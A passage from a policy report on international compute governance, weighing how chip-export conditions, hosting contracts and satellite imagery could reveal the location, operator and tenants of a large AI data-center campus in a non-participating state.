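| Size | Number of chips | Megawatts rented | A rough estimate |
| Operator | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Tenant | Only if the buyer discloses it | The direct customer | Often not |
| Earliest warning | Before the chips ship | When the customer signs | When builders clear the land |

#### Chip-supplier conditions

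If the chip supplier's home state is a party, it could refuse to license an export until the buyer discloses the campus's address, operator and main tenants. Few governments would need to cooperate because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. The condition would not apply to a campus that used chips from outside this supply chain.

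Enforcing it is more difficult. Avellar and Grunewald examine ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, and none would tell other governments everything they needed to know:

- Before an export, suppliers can search company records for hidden owners. This can expose a shell company, but it's a one-time check and won't detect a tenant who arrives later.
- Once the chips are running, servers at known locations can send them signals and time the replies to estimate how far away they are. A worldwide network might cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It can confirm a location but can't give advance notice, because the method doesn't work until someone installs the chips.
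- A supplier's government can ask the owner to send a particular chip to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A prompt delivery suggests that the chip was in the country but doesn't show which building it came from.
- Inspectors can check serial numbers on site if the host lets them in. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used replica servers with copied labels to deceive inspectors.

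Resale is another problem. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical without help from that company's government. A nonparty host might refuse to help.

#### Hosting contracts

Contracts can give earlier warning than chip shipments. By September 2026 DayOne's customers had booked 2.3 gigawatts, about as much as DayOne had in service (962 megawatts) and under construction (1,328 megawatts) combined, so customers must be signing for some space before it's ready. DayOne says it can build in 8.5 to 12 months, so a report at signing could give other governments most of a year's notice.

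If State B were a party, it could require its company to rent only from data centers that agreed to disclose their location, total computing load and operator. DayOne's leases generally run for 10 to 15 years, so a disclosure clause in the lease could also produce updates long after the data center opened. Lenders and cloud companies from party states could ask for similar terms.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that cloud providers verify the identity of large customers, log their use and refuse access to unverified ones. The operator of the invented campus could do this by contract even if state A had no law requiring it, but it would have little reason to unless a customer, lender or chip supplier insisted. DayOne rents out space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers, so a landlord like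 DayOne may not know how many chips are in the building.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the operator broke its promise to disclose, state B's company could sue or leave, but other governments would have no claim. The company might not want to complain, because it would risk losing computing power it needed.

#### Outside observation

Satellites can photograph a 500-megawatt campus without anyone's permission, and its size makes it easier to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. In the available sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that size. Images of cleared land, new roofs and cooling equipment could also show roughly when the campus would open.

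Coverage is improving, but Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Permits are among Epoch's best sources on future plans, but many countries don't publish them. Without them, a planned campus may go unnoticed until builders clear the land.

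Observers can also misjudge what they see. Epoch says that standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Electricity records might help, but a nonparty host could tell its utility not to share them. Scher and Thiergart also warn that measuring a whole site's power is ineffective if other power-hungry computing takes place in the same building.

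The secretariat could combine these sources in a provisional entry. Satellite images would show the location, suppliers would give the approximate number of chips, and state B's company would name the operator. The entry would have its own facility number and a label showing that no government had confirmed it. The secretariat could invite the host and state A to correct it, though neither would have to reply. If one of them joined later, it could confirm the entry under the same number, so the campus wouldn't appear twice.
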